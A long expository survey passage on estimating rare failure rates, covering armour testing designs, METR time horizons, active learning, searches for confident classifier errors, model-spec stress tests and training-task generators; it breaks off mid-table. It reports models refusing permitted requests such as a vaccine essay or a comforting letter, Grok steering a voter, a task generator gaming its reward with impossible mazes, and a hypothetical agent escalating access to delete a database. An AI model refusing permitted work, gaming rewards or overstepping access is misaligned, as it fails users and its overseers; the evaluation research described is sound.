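To extrapolate from V50, a tester also needs to know how quickly the curve rises. *Tutorial on Sensitivity Testing in Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (Johnson, Freeman and Chen, 2016) shows how a test can fail to measure this. If the armour stops four shots at 1,500 feet per second and fails to stop four at 3,000, any sufficiently steep curve between those speeds fits the results almost perfectly, so the data give no usable estimate of the slope. The tester needs results that overlap, such as a shot that goes through at 1,875 and one that the armour stops at 2,625.

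For a logistic curve there is a best place to put the shots. The curve has two unknowns, its midpoint and its width σ, which is 1 divided by the discrimination. With two unknowns, Fisher information becomes a small table of numbers, and a quantity called its determinant measures how tightly the results limit both unknowns together. If a tester fires equal numbers of shots at two speeds, x₁ and x₂, the determinant is proportional to

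w₁ × w₂ × (x₁ − x₂)²

where w is P(1 − P) at each speed. Firing every shot at V50 makes w as large as possible, but then x₁ − x₂ is zero and the test can't measure the slope at all. Moving the two speeds apart increases the distance between them but lowers w.

Suppose the chance of going through is δ at the lower speed and 1 − δ at the higher one. The distance between them is 2σ ln((1 − δ)/δ), so the tester should choose the δ that maximises

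δ(1 − δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

This rises from 0 at δ = 0.5 to 0.178 at 0.3 and a maximum of 0.224 at 0.176, then falls to 0.198 at 0.1 and 0.045 at 0.01. So half the shots should be at the speed where 17.6% go through, and half at the speed where 82.4% do.

Testers don't know those speeds in advance. A newer method called 3Pod first finds one speed at which a shot goes through and another at which the armour holds. It then searches for the range of speeds where the two outcomes overlap, and then places shots where they best measure the curve. It can also reserve some shots for a particular target, such as V10.

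### Aiming at the rare failures directly

Small changes to the up-and-down rule move the shots away from V50. In the k-in-a-row method, the tester raises the speed only after the armour has stopped k shots in a row, but lowers it after any shot that goes through. The shots then settle around the speed at which k stops in a row have an even chance, so (1 − F)^k = 1/2. That is the 29% point for k = 2 and the 16% point for k = 4. The tester would need 69 stops in a row before every step up to reach the 1% point, and 693 to reach the 0.1% point.

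The biased-coin method uses chance instead of a count. After a stop, the tester raises the speed with probability t/(1 − t), where t is the target, and otherwise repeats the same speed. For V10, that probability is one in nine.

The Robbins-Monro method uses unequal steps. When the target is V10, a shot that goes through lowers the next shot's speed by 0.9 of a step, and a stopped shot raises it by 0.1. These moves cancel out on average when one shot in ten goes through. The steps shrink during the test so that the speed can settle.

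### What the armour simulation found

Johnson, Freeman and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compared these approaches by simulation in *Ballistic Resistance Testing Techniques*. They tried seven methods with 20 or 40 shots each. The simulated armour had a V50 of 2,400 feet per second and a standard deviation of 75 or 150. They also varied the tester's starting guesses. The guessed V50 was either correct or two standard deviations off, and the guessed standard deviation was a third, half, double or triple the true value. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings 1,000 times.

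Two variants of Robbins-Monro gave the least biased estimates of V10 but the most biased estimates of V50. For V10, 3Pod ranked third and up-and-down last. Methods that placed their shots near V50 tended to give V10 estimates that were biased towards V50.

For armour, that error is in the dangerous direction, because V50 is higher than V10. With a standard deviation of 75 feet per second, the true V10 is about 2,304 feet per second. If the estimate of V10 were 25 feet per second too high, about 17% of shots at the estimated speed would go through, instead of 10%.

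3Pod did well on both targets and was less sensitive to bad starting guesses, which is why Johnson and colleagues favour it for estimating several points on the curve. But they generated the results from a normal curve and then fitted a normal curve to them, so the simulation didn't test what happens when the assumed shape is wrong. The simulation also didn't cover points further into the tail than V10.

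### Further out, the ranking can reverse

Statisticians have run similar simulations for the 99% and 99.9% points, using 20, 35 or 50 trials. When the assumed curve had the right shape, methods that measured the whole curve and extrapolated from it were more accurate than methods that aimed at the extreme point. But the extrapolating methods also lost more accuracy when the assumed shape was wrong.

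A Fisher information calculation shows how both sets of results can be right. The table gives the number of trials needed to locate a point on a logistic curve with a standard error of one unit, where σ = 1. The middle column assumes that every trial is at the target, the best case for a method that aims there. The last column assumes the trials are split between the 17.6% and 82.4% points.

| Failure rate to locate | All trials at the target | Half at 17.6%, half at 82.4% |
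|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 11 | 21 |
| 1% | 101 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 1,001 | 145 |

Testing directly at the target takes fewer trials when the target is the 10% failure point, which is as far out as the armour simulation went. Around the 1% point, failures are so rare that most trials there provide very little information, and measuring the curve where failures are common starts to take fewer trials. With a normal curve, the two approaches need the same number of trials at about 1%. At 0.1%, measuring where failures are common appears to need far fewer trials, but that depends on the curve keeping the same shape that far out.

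Fitting a whole curve also works poorly if the trials are in the wrong places. *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (Christensen and Novik, 2026) simulated tests of explosives with six differently shaped curves and targets from 10% to 90%. With 30 trials, up-and-down followed by a fitted normal curve had much larger errors overall than the biased-coin method or a Robbins-Monro variant, even when the true curve was normal. None of the three methods gave reliable confidence intervals for extreme points with that many trials, and Christensen and Novik recommend about 100.

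Christensen and Novik mainly criticize a widely used United Nations test, in which the tester lowers the force on an explosive until it fails to react six times in a row. Researchers often treat the result as the force that sets off one sample in six, but it also depends on which forces the tester tries on the way down. When they tested the explosive PETN with the standard set of forces, the result was 80 newtons, which classifies PETN as insensitive to friction. With every intermediate force included, the result was 48 newtons, which classifies it as sensitive. A tester who made tasks easier until an AI agent passed six in a row would have the same problem.

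### Two curves that agree until failures are rare

A tester who measures only near the halfway point can miss a large error in the curve's shape. For example, a logistic curve and a normal curve can both give 50% success at one difficulty and 80% one unit easier. Each easier step multiplies the logistic curve's odds of success by four, so four steps from the halfway point give odds of 256 to 1. On the normal curve, each step adds 0.84 standard deviations, so four steps give odds of about 2,600 to 1.

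| Units easier than the 50% point | Failure rate, logistic | Failure rate, normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.038% |
| 5 | 0.098% | 0.0013% |

The logistic and normal curves' predictions differ about tenfold four units out. Halfway between the two points where the curves agree, they predict failure rates of 33.3% and 33.7%, and a tester would need tens of thousands of trials there to tell them apart. A thousand trials four units out would distinguish them much better, because the logistic curve predicts about four failures and the normal curve predicts a 68% chance of none.

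More trials near the 50% point will make the fitted midpoint more precise, but they won't show which curve shape is right. The confidence interval for a rare-failure point will shrink too, because the software calculates it as if the chosen shape were correct.

### Failures that have nothing to do with difficulty

Both of those curves also assume that failures keep getting rarer as tasks get easier. But if an agent's connection to its tools breaks in 1% of runs, whatever the task, its success rate is 0.99 times what the curve predicts.

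At the old 50% point, success falls to 49.5%. Detecting a drop that small takes about 40,000 trials and requires knowing exactly where the 50% point was before. Otherwise the drop looks like slightly lower ability.

The same fault is obvious on very easy tasks. If it causes a breakdown in 1% of trials, 300 easy trials have a 95% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. If the agent would otherwise fail one time in 100,000, the chance of seeing a failure in those trials without the fault is only 0.3%, so even one failure is strong evidence that the curve is missing something.

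Researchers who test hearing and eyesight have long known about such lapses. People sometimes respond wrongly even to an obvious signal, and Oron notes that it is common to add extra terms to the curve for these errors. To estimate those terms, a tester has to run trials on easy inputs, because trials near the 50% point contain almost no information about a 1% lapse rate.

Lapses also limit which failure rates a tester can target. If 1% of runs fail whatever the task, success never rises above 99%, so no difficulty level will produce a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A curve that leaves out lapses would still give a difficulty level for that rate.

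### Reaching a rare failure in stages

In *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling*, Broniatowski and Miranda (2021) worked on metal parts for aircraft engines. They wanted to find the stress at which one specimen in 1,000 would fail within a set number of load cycles, while testing far fewer than 1,000 specimens.

They began by simulating up-and-down tests of 100 trials. The estimated stress was off by about 40% on average with one assumed distribution of strengths and by about 180% with another. In the second case the average estimate was a negative stress, which is impossible.

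These figures probably exaggerate the method's weakness. In the first case, the step was three times the standard deviation, although the recommended maximum is twice. In the second, the fitted spread was too large by 154% on average, but the Fisher information implies that 100 such trials should measure it to within about 22%. Even a well-fitted curve of the right shape would typically misjudge the 1-in-1,000 stress by about 24%.

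Their alternative is splitting, which physicists introduced in 1951 for simulating rare events. It breaks the path to a rare event into stages, each of which is fairly common among the cases that reached the one before:

P(rare event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

Broniatowski and Miranda recommend stages that each have a failure probability of 0.2 to 0.3. Five stages at one in four give a final probability of 1/1,024. With 50 trials per stage, a tester would expect 12 or 13 failures at each. Running all 250 trials on ordinary specimens at the final stress would probably produce none. If the stages are right, the 250 staged trials estimate the final probability about as precisely as 3,400 direct ones.

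Splitting and boundary-seeking both benefit from the fact that trials with uncertain outcomes are informative, but splitting moves to a more extreme group of cases at each stage. Obtaining those cases is the hard part. In a simulation of two aircraft, a tester can save the runs in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, continue many copies of each run, save the copies in which they came within 1,000 feet, and repeat the process at smaller distances.

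Metal specimens are harder to select for weakness, because nobody can identify the weakest ones without breaking them. Broniatowski and Miranda propose making weak specimens deliberately, by putting spherical flaws up to 1.8 millimetres wide inside them. This works only if a specimen with a machined flaw fails in the same way as a naturally weak one.

The staged method also had large errors in their simulations. With 250 trials, the average error in the estimated extreme point ranged from 22% to 50% in size across three heavy-tailed cases, and individual estimates varied widely. The errors were large partly because each trial showed only whether the specimen broke. A standard method that used every specimen's exact strength had average errors of 5% to 12%.

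To use splitting on an AI system, testers need a measure of how close each run came to failing. An agent that deletes a company's database may first look for administrator access, then obtain it, then prepare the command, and a tester could estimate the chance of each stage. But if a chatbot gives a lethal drug dose in one reply out of 1,000 and the other 999 look normal, there may be no useful intermediate stage.

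### METR's time horizon

The best-known 50% point in AI testing is METR's time horizon, the task length at which an agent's fitted success curve crosses 50%. METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken in successful human attempts. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of that length, and METR also uses it to estimate an 80% horizon.

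For OpenAI's GPT-5 the two horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*.

By early 2026 the newest models could do all but a few of the tasks in METR's test suite (METR, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explained that the interval was wide because the agent could already do nearly everything in the suite. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

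#### From 80% to 99.9%

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, but anyone can easily calculate one from the GPT-5 figures, and the calculation shows why METR might be reluctant to publish it. The table shows the results of extending two curves, each of which matches both published values.

| Success rate | Task length, logistic curve | Task length, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
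| 80% | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1.7 seconds | 16 seconds |

At 99.9% the answers differ ninefold, and neither describes a task that anyone would want to time.

METR's own reasons are practical. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably. The result would also be more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. METR still expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way.

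That is a reasonable guess about how fast the horizons grow. It is less informative about how long they are, and it assumes that no other kind of failure becomes the main one on easy tasks. If GPT-5 had a constant 1% lapse rate on top of its fitted curve, its 80% horizon would be only about 6% shorter, but it would have no 99.9% horizon. Both published horizons could double on schedule for years while the lapse rate stayed the same.

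The curve also mixes tasks that an agent always fails with tasks it fails only sometimes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 1% failure rate on short tasks could likewise mean that the agent always fails one task in 100, or that it fails every task once in 100 runs. Users could learn to avoid tasks that always fail, but they couldn't avoid occasional failures spread across every task.

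#### Is human time the right scale?

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, the horizontal axis. Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

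GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies within that flat stretch. If a 5-minute task is hardly easier for an agent than a 25-minute one, requiring slightly more than 80% success could shorten the horizon greatly. A straight line on METR's scale would not show this.

The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

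Few tasks were near the 50% point. A critical essay, *How to game the METR plot*, counted 14 tasks that were one to four hours long, the range that included the horizons of 2025's leading models. The curve is also fitted to results from shorter and longer tasks, so the estimate doesn't depend only on those 14, but they were the main direct check on it.

METR enlarged its suite in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the new tasks are much longer and some call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Longer tasks should help locate the 50% point of the strongest models, but they do little to help estimate a 99% horizon,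 which depends on short tasks.

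## Active learning near the decision boundary, and the confident errors it skips

Active learning chooses inputs near the halfway point to train a better model, much as armour testers and designers of adaptive tests do for measurement. It suits problems where examples are plentiful but labels are expensive, such as medical scans that only a radiologist can read. Software selects the examples that would be most useful, and people label only those.

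Kottke, Herde and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Optimal Probabilistic Active Learning Using a Bayesian Approach*, describe the usual active learning loop. The software picks an example from a pool of unlabelled ones. A person labels it, the software adds it to the training set and retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the labelling budget runs out. Methods differ mainly in how they pick the next example.

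### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling, the popular method of picking the example the classifier is least certain about, can save a lot of labels. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 tumours sorted by size, and every tumour above some unknown size is malignant. A doctor labels the middle one. If it is malignant, the boundary is among the smaller tumours, so the doctor next labels the middle one of those. Ten labels are enough to find the boundary, because each one halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Ten tumours chosen at random would leave about a sixth of the range in doubt on average. Engineers use similar searches to find the conditions under which a simulated car starts to crash.

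Halving works here because there is only one boundary and the doctor never makes a mistake. If the doctor gets the first label wrong, the search moves to the wrong half and stays there. If some very small tumours are also malignant, the search will probably never look at them. Kottke and colleagues criticise uncertainty sampling in general for this second problem, saying that it doesn't search for large regions that the classifier gets wrong and can do worse than choosing examples at random.

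### Committees and the mutual-information score

Another approach is to train several classifiers, called a committee, and ask people to label the examples on which they disagree most. The members might differ because each learned from a different random part of the labelled data. Disagreement shows that the labels so far are compatible with more than one answer.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this idea into a score based on mutual information, which measures how much a label is expected to reveal about which model is right. The score uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with predicted probability q, the entropy in bits is

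h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 when q is 50% and 0 when q is 0% or 100%. The score for an example is

h(average prediction of the plausible models) − average of h(each model's prediction)

The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew which model was right, and no label can remove it.

Suppose the software predicts who will win a match. In one match the players toss a coin, so every plausible model gives each player a 50% chance. In another, a newcomer plays the local chess champion. Half of the plausible models give the newcomer a 0% chance of winning and half give 100%, which also averages 50%. Uncertainty sampling rates the two matches as equally useful, even though the chess result would rule out half of the models and the coin toss wouldn't favour any model over another.

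The table gives the scores for these matches and for three other cases.

| Case | Predictions of the plausible models | Average prediction | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty no label can remove | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | All say 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Newcomer | Half say 0%, half say 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mild dispute | Half say 30%, half say 70% | 50% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
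| Lone dissenter | Nine in ten say 0%, one in ten says 100% | 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Shared mistake | All say 0%, but the answer is yes | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lone dissenter scores four times as high as the mild dispute, even though its average prediction is much further from 50%. The mutual-information score therefore doesn't always favour examples with average predictions near 50%. In adaptive testing terms, the coin toss is an item with no discrimination, so its Fisher information is zero even though the chance of success is 50%.

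Houlsby and colleagues note that a rule based only on total uncertainty can keep choosing noisy examples near the boundary. Software that generates training tasks can similarly produce tasks whose outcome is random. The mutual-information score is zero for a purely random outcome, but it is also zero for a confident mistake that all the models share.

The score also doesn't depend on which inputs people will actually use. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) tested it on pools of 100 to 100,000 examples. The classifier became less accurate as the pool grew, because larger pools contain more strange examples and these get high scores. Labelling a strange example can reveal a lot about the model without improving any prediction that matters. Their alternative measures how much a label should reduce uncertainty in predictions on inputs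 drawn at random from those expected in use, which brings representative sampling back into the method.

### Wrong labels near the boundary

The examples a classifier finds hardest are often hard for people too. Uncertainty sampling may therefore collect more wrong labels than random sampling, and a wrong label might do more harm near the boundary than elsewhere. Uy (2026) tried to separate these two problems in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*.

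Uy used public datasets on breast tumours, banknotes and signals from a gamma-ray telescope. Each training run started with 20 correct labels and added five at a time until it had 120, choosing them at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy repeated every comparison 100 times and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class. With correct labels throughout, uncertainty sampling did better than random selection on all three datasets, by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points averaged over the run. On the tumour data, the advantage peaked at 2.5 points with 35 labels and had shrunk to 0.3 points by 400 labels.

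Uy then made some labels wrong, at average rates of up to 30%. In one version, every label was equally likely to be wrong. In another, labels were more likely to be wrong near the boundary of a separate reference classifier. For example, with an average error rate of 10% and an average difficulty of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, Uy's formula makes about 42% of labels wrong at the boundary and 2% on the easiest examples.

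On the tumour data, at every average error rate from 2.5% to 20%, errors near the boundary reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than evenly spread errors did. Uy found no such effect on the other two datasets. Uncertainty sampling still did at least as well as random sampling on average at every error rate tested.

To test whether the placement of errors matters apart from their number, Uy spread errors evenly but raised their rate until uncertainty sampling collected about as many wrong labels as before. If errors near the boundary are especially harmful, the classifier should now do better. It did no better on the tumour or banknote data, and on the telescope data it did 1.4 to 1.9 points worse at two of the error rates, so errors near the boundary were less harmful there. The results don't support the idea that errors near the boundary are always worse, though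 Uy cautions that they don't prove placement is harmless. The errors were simulated, and real annotators may make different ones.

Uy suggests getting repeated labels or an expert opinion on uncertain examples. Repeated labels help least where errors are most common. If each label has a 42% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is still wrong about 38% of the time. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong about 10% of the time. An expert is therefore a better choice for the hardest cases.

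On the telescope data, uncertainty sampling also had a problem even when the labels were correct. The telescope has to tell gamma rays from background signals, and according to its documentation, mistaking background for a gamma ray is the worse error. With 120 correct labels, balanced accuracy was 1.1 points higher with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling. But when Uy allowed the classifier to accept only 1% of the background, its gamma-ray detection rate was 3.2 points lower with uncertainty sampling than with random sampling, and with a 10% limit it was 9.2 points lower. One possible reason is that detection under a strict limit depends on how well the classifier ranks signals far from the boundary, where uncertainty sampling had collected few labels.

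### A white dog

Uncertainty sampling can miss an error if the classifier is confident in its wrong answer. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the training photos perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Researchers call such confident errors unknown unknowns.

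The classifier's success probability on the white dog is 0 and its confidence is near 100%, so boundary-seeking skips the photo by either measure. A committee might catch the error if some members had learned to use colour and others the shape of the nose. If they had all learned colour, they would agree that the dog is a cat.

Many companies also miss confident errors when they check their classifiers. As Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* explains, a person checks a photo only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat.

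#### Paying people to beat the machine

Random checks can find confident errors, but slowly. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) considers a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of page, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier let through, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it blocked.

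Attenberg and colleagues instead paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to find pages that the classifier would get wrong. Their first design paid the same bonus for every error. Workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had blocked, because those were easier to find. They then set separate tasks for the two kinds of error and based the bonus on the classifier's confidence, paying up to 50 cents for an error it was certain about. The new design was a form of worst-case search that used confidence as a proxy for severity.

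For comparison, student interns checked pages sampled evenly across all levels of confidence. For hate speech, 9% of the pages the students checked were errors, compared with 27% of the pages the workers submitted. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were severe, meaning that the classifier was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless. Most of the errors the students found were near the decision boundary.

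These percentages overstate the workers' efficiency. The system showed workers the classifier's verdict before they submitted a page, so they could discard pages it had classified correctly, and the 27% excludes those pages. The severity of the errors they found is stronger evidence for the method.

The confident errors also formed patterns. When the researchers trained a new model on the workers' pages alone, it distinguished offensive pages from harmless ones fairly accurately, which would be unlikely if the pages were unrelated. But a model trained on the workers' pages did poorly on the students' errors, and the reverse was also true. Fixing the errors near the boundary would probably have left most of the confident ones in place.

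#### Automating the search

Lakkaraju and colleagues used these patterns to automate the search. Their software takes inputs that a classifier has assigned to one important class with more than 65% confidence, and groups those with similar features and confidence. A person then labels one input from each group. After that, the software samples more from groups where it has found errors, but occasionally returns to groups it has sampled little.

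They tested this on film reviews, sentences labelled as fact or opinion, Amazon reviews and photos of pets, each time with a classifier whose training data had a known gap. For the photos, the gap was the one in the white dog example. The software soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped the white cats. It collected more reward, mainly from finding errors, than random choice or a search that started with the least confident predictions.

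*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) objects to the 65% threshold. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding errors there may only confirm that its confidence is accurate. The paper proposes dividing the number of errors found by the number that the confidence values predict. For example, 35 errors in 100 inputs at 65% confidence give a ratio of 1, so they reveal nothing new. Twenty errors in 100 inputs at 95% confidence give a ratio of 4, which means the classifier is badly overconfident.

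By this measure, the choice of search method often made little difference. Maurer and Bennette compared four methods on versions of the same datasets, with 100 labels each. On the film reviews and the fact-or-opinion sentences, the classifiers were most overconfident just above the threshold, and starting with the least confident predictions worked about as well as any other method. On the Amazon reviews and pet photos, the overconfidence was mostly at higher confidence levels, and their own method usually did best. Its typical ratio on the photos was 1.6 times that of both the least-confident search and the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. So a tester who doesn't know where a classifier is overconfident can't assume that errors near the boundary will reveal the overconfidence.

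People and software can also look for confident errors together. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning readable rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then asking crowd workers to find examples that break each rule. Given the rule "white fur means cat", a worker would look for photos of white-furred animals that aren't cats.

### Looking for molecules in the wrong place

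Uncertainty can also be a poor guide for making discoveries. In *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery*, El-Kholy and Hayman (2026) tested it as a guide in the search for new molecules in TMC-1, a cold cloud of gas in space. In 2021, other researchers had published a list of candidate molecules, with a predicted abundance for each and an estimate of its uncertainty. El-Kholy and Hayman ranked about 1,400 candidates in several ways as of the start of each year from 2022 to 2025, and checked which rankings put later discoveries near the top.

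Astronomers later detected 29 of the candidate molecules. None of the 29 were in the most uncertain tenth of the list, and 22 were in the least uncertain quarter. If uncertainty had no connection with detection, those numbers should have been about three and seven. Ranking the candidates from most to least uncertain placed a detected molecule above an undetected one only 21% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order and 87% for a ranking that combined seven features of each molecule.

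El-Kholy and Hayman write that "the failure is one of objective, not of the uncertainty estimate itself". Uncertainty sampling picks the molecules whose measurement would most improve the model of abundances. These were mostly large molecules unlike any already found in the cloud, and astronomers rarely detect such molecules. The uncertainty estimates helped find detections once the ranking favoured low uncertainty over high, and the combined ranking gave them more weight than any other feature.

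Learning from new results still helped when the software chose the molecules most likely to be detectable. In a simulation by El-Kholy and Hayman that updated the ranking after every five observations, this approach typically found half of the 63 known detections on the list within 200 observations, while a random search would need about 718.

The data have an important bias because astronomers can only detect molecules they search for, and they need laboratory measurements of a molecule before they can search for it. Small molecules similar to known ones are probably more likely to have been measured, so some of the uncertain candidates may be present in the cloud but untested. The study also didn't check whether measuring the uncertain molecules would have improved the abundance model, which is the purpose of uncertainty sampling.

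A safety tester has yet another objective, which is to find failures. Low uncertainty predicted detections in TMC-1, but that is no reason to expect it to predict failures in an AI system.

### Finding gaps in written rules

Disagreement between models can reveal problems in their developers' instructions as well as in the models themselves. Some AI companies publish a model specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests that different models handle differently, to find where the rules in these documents conflict or leave too much open.

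The researchers started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business optimization", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models wrote requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the company's board, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve its IT costs. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user clearly favoured one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

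Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the twelve ratings for whichever value divided the models more. More than 70,000 scenarios scored 1.5 or higher, which counted as high disagreement.

To check whether disagreement pointed to faults in the rules, Zhang and colleagues had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. They flagged an answer if a majority of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table shows the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

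| Scenarios | At least one model flagged | All five models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues are most interested in the cases where all five models fail. If five models respond very differently and every response breaks the rules, there may be no response that complies. Their example is a request that could be dangerous or could be legitimate research, where helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the rule to "assume best intentions".

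A reviewer would expect to find about 51 such cases in 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagree, compared with 11 in 1,000 random scenarios. Some of that increase may be only because the scenarios are harder, since the share with at least one flagged model also more than tripled.

The numbers also depend heavily on the judges. In a further sample of the most disputed scenarios, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, and 49.4% of the time when a flag from any one judge was enough. The judges' agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues treat this disagreement as more evidence that the specification is ambiguous, since most of the disputes were about what a rule meant. The disagreement also prevents a precise estimate of how often the models broke the rules.

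A score based on disagreement can miss a fault in a single model. If eleven models receive the same rating, the twelfth can push the score above 1.5 only if its rating is at the opposite end of the scale. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for answers rated at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. They found Grok 4 telling an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris, and Claude models declining to write a comforting letter in the voice of a user's dead father.

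Disagreement between models is even less useful for finding mistakes they all make. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the specification, which tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and says that no topic is off limits. It is debatable whether the models or the specification should change. A search for disagreement would have missed this case, which Zhang and colleagues found because they also checked scenarios on which the models agreed.

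## Training on tasks solved about half the time

Software picks the examples that people label in active learning, and it can also invent the tasks in reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner tries a task, receives a reward that depends on the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. It has little to learn from tasks it always solves, so some researchers used worst-case search to find harder ones by rewarding a task generator whenever the learner failed. But the generator can earn that reward most easily by making impossible tasks.

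### Walling off the goal

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal in small grid mazes while seeing only nearby squares. A generator built each maze by placing the agent, the goal and some blocks. When the researchers rewarded the generator for the agent's failures, it made mazes with unreachable goals. They saw the same problem with a simulated one-legged robot whose joints the generator could push. When they removed the limits on how hard the generator could push, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

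Unsolvable tasks also make the worst case useless for comparing agents. If even one possible maze has no solution, every agent's worst result is a failure, so an agent that solves all the other mazes ranks no higher than one that solves none.

Dennis and colleagues replaced the failure reward with regret, the gap between the best achievable result on a task and the learner's result. An unsolvable maze has no regret, because nobody could have done better. To estimate the best achievable result on a new maze, their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first. Both try each maze several times, and the generator's reward is

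second agent's best score − first agent's average score

If the goal is unreachable, both agents score zero, and so does the generator. When agents also score more for finishing quickly, the generator scores highest with the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. As the first agent improves, the generator has to make harder mazes to score above zero.

The researchers tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. PAIRED's agents solved one labyrinth in 40% of trials, agents trained against the worst-case generator in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in 0%. On another maze the figures were, in the same order, 18%, 0% and 0%.

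But the accuracy of a regret estimate depends on the second agent's ability. If neither agent can solve a hard maze, PAIRED treats it as impossible. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found another weakness. PAIRED's generator had 25 blocks available but used fewer and fewer of them, until the mazes were almost empty.

### Learnability

When each attempt either passes or fails, regret is the best achievable success rate minus the learner's success rate, p. The best achievable rate is 1 on a solvable task and 0 on an impossible one, so regret is 1 − p on solvable tasks and 0 on impossible ones. Maximising true regret is therefore still worst-case search, but only among solvable tasks. It gives the highest rank to solvable tasks that the learner never solves, even though the learner has no successes on them to learn from.

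A task's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is how often the learner succeeds at it. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) explain this as the chance of improvement times the room for improvement. The chance of improvement is p because each success gives the learner something worth repeating, and 1 − p is how much better it could still do.

| Task | p | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
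|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
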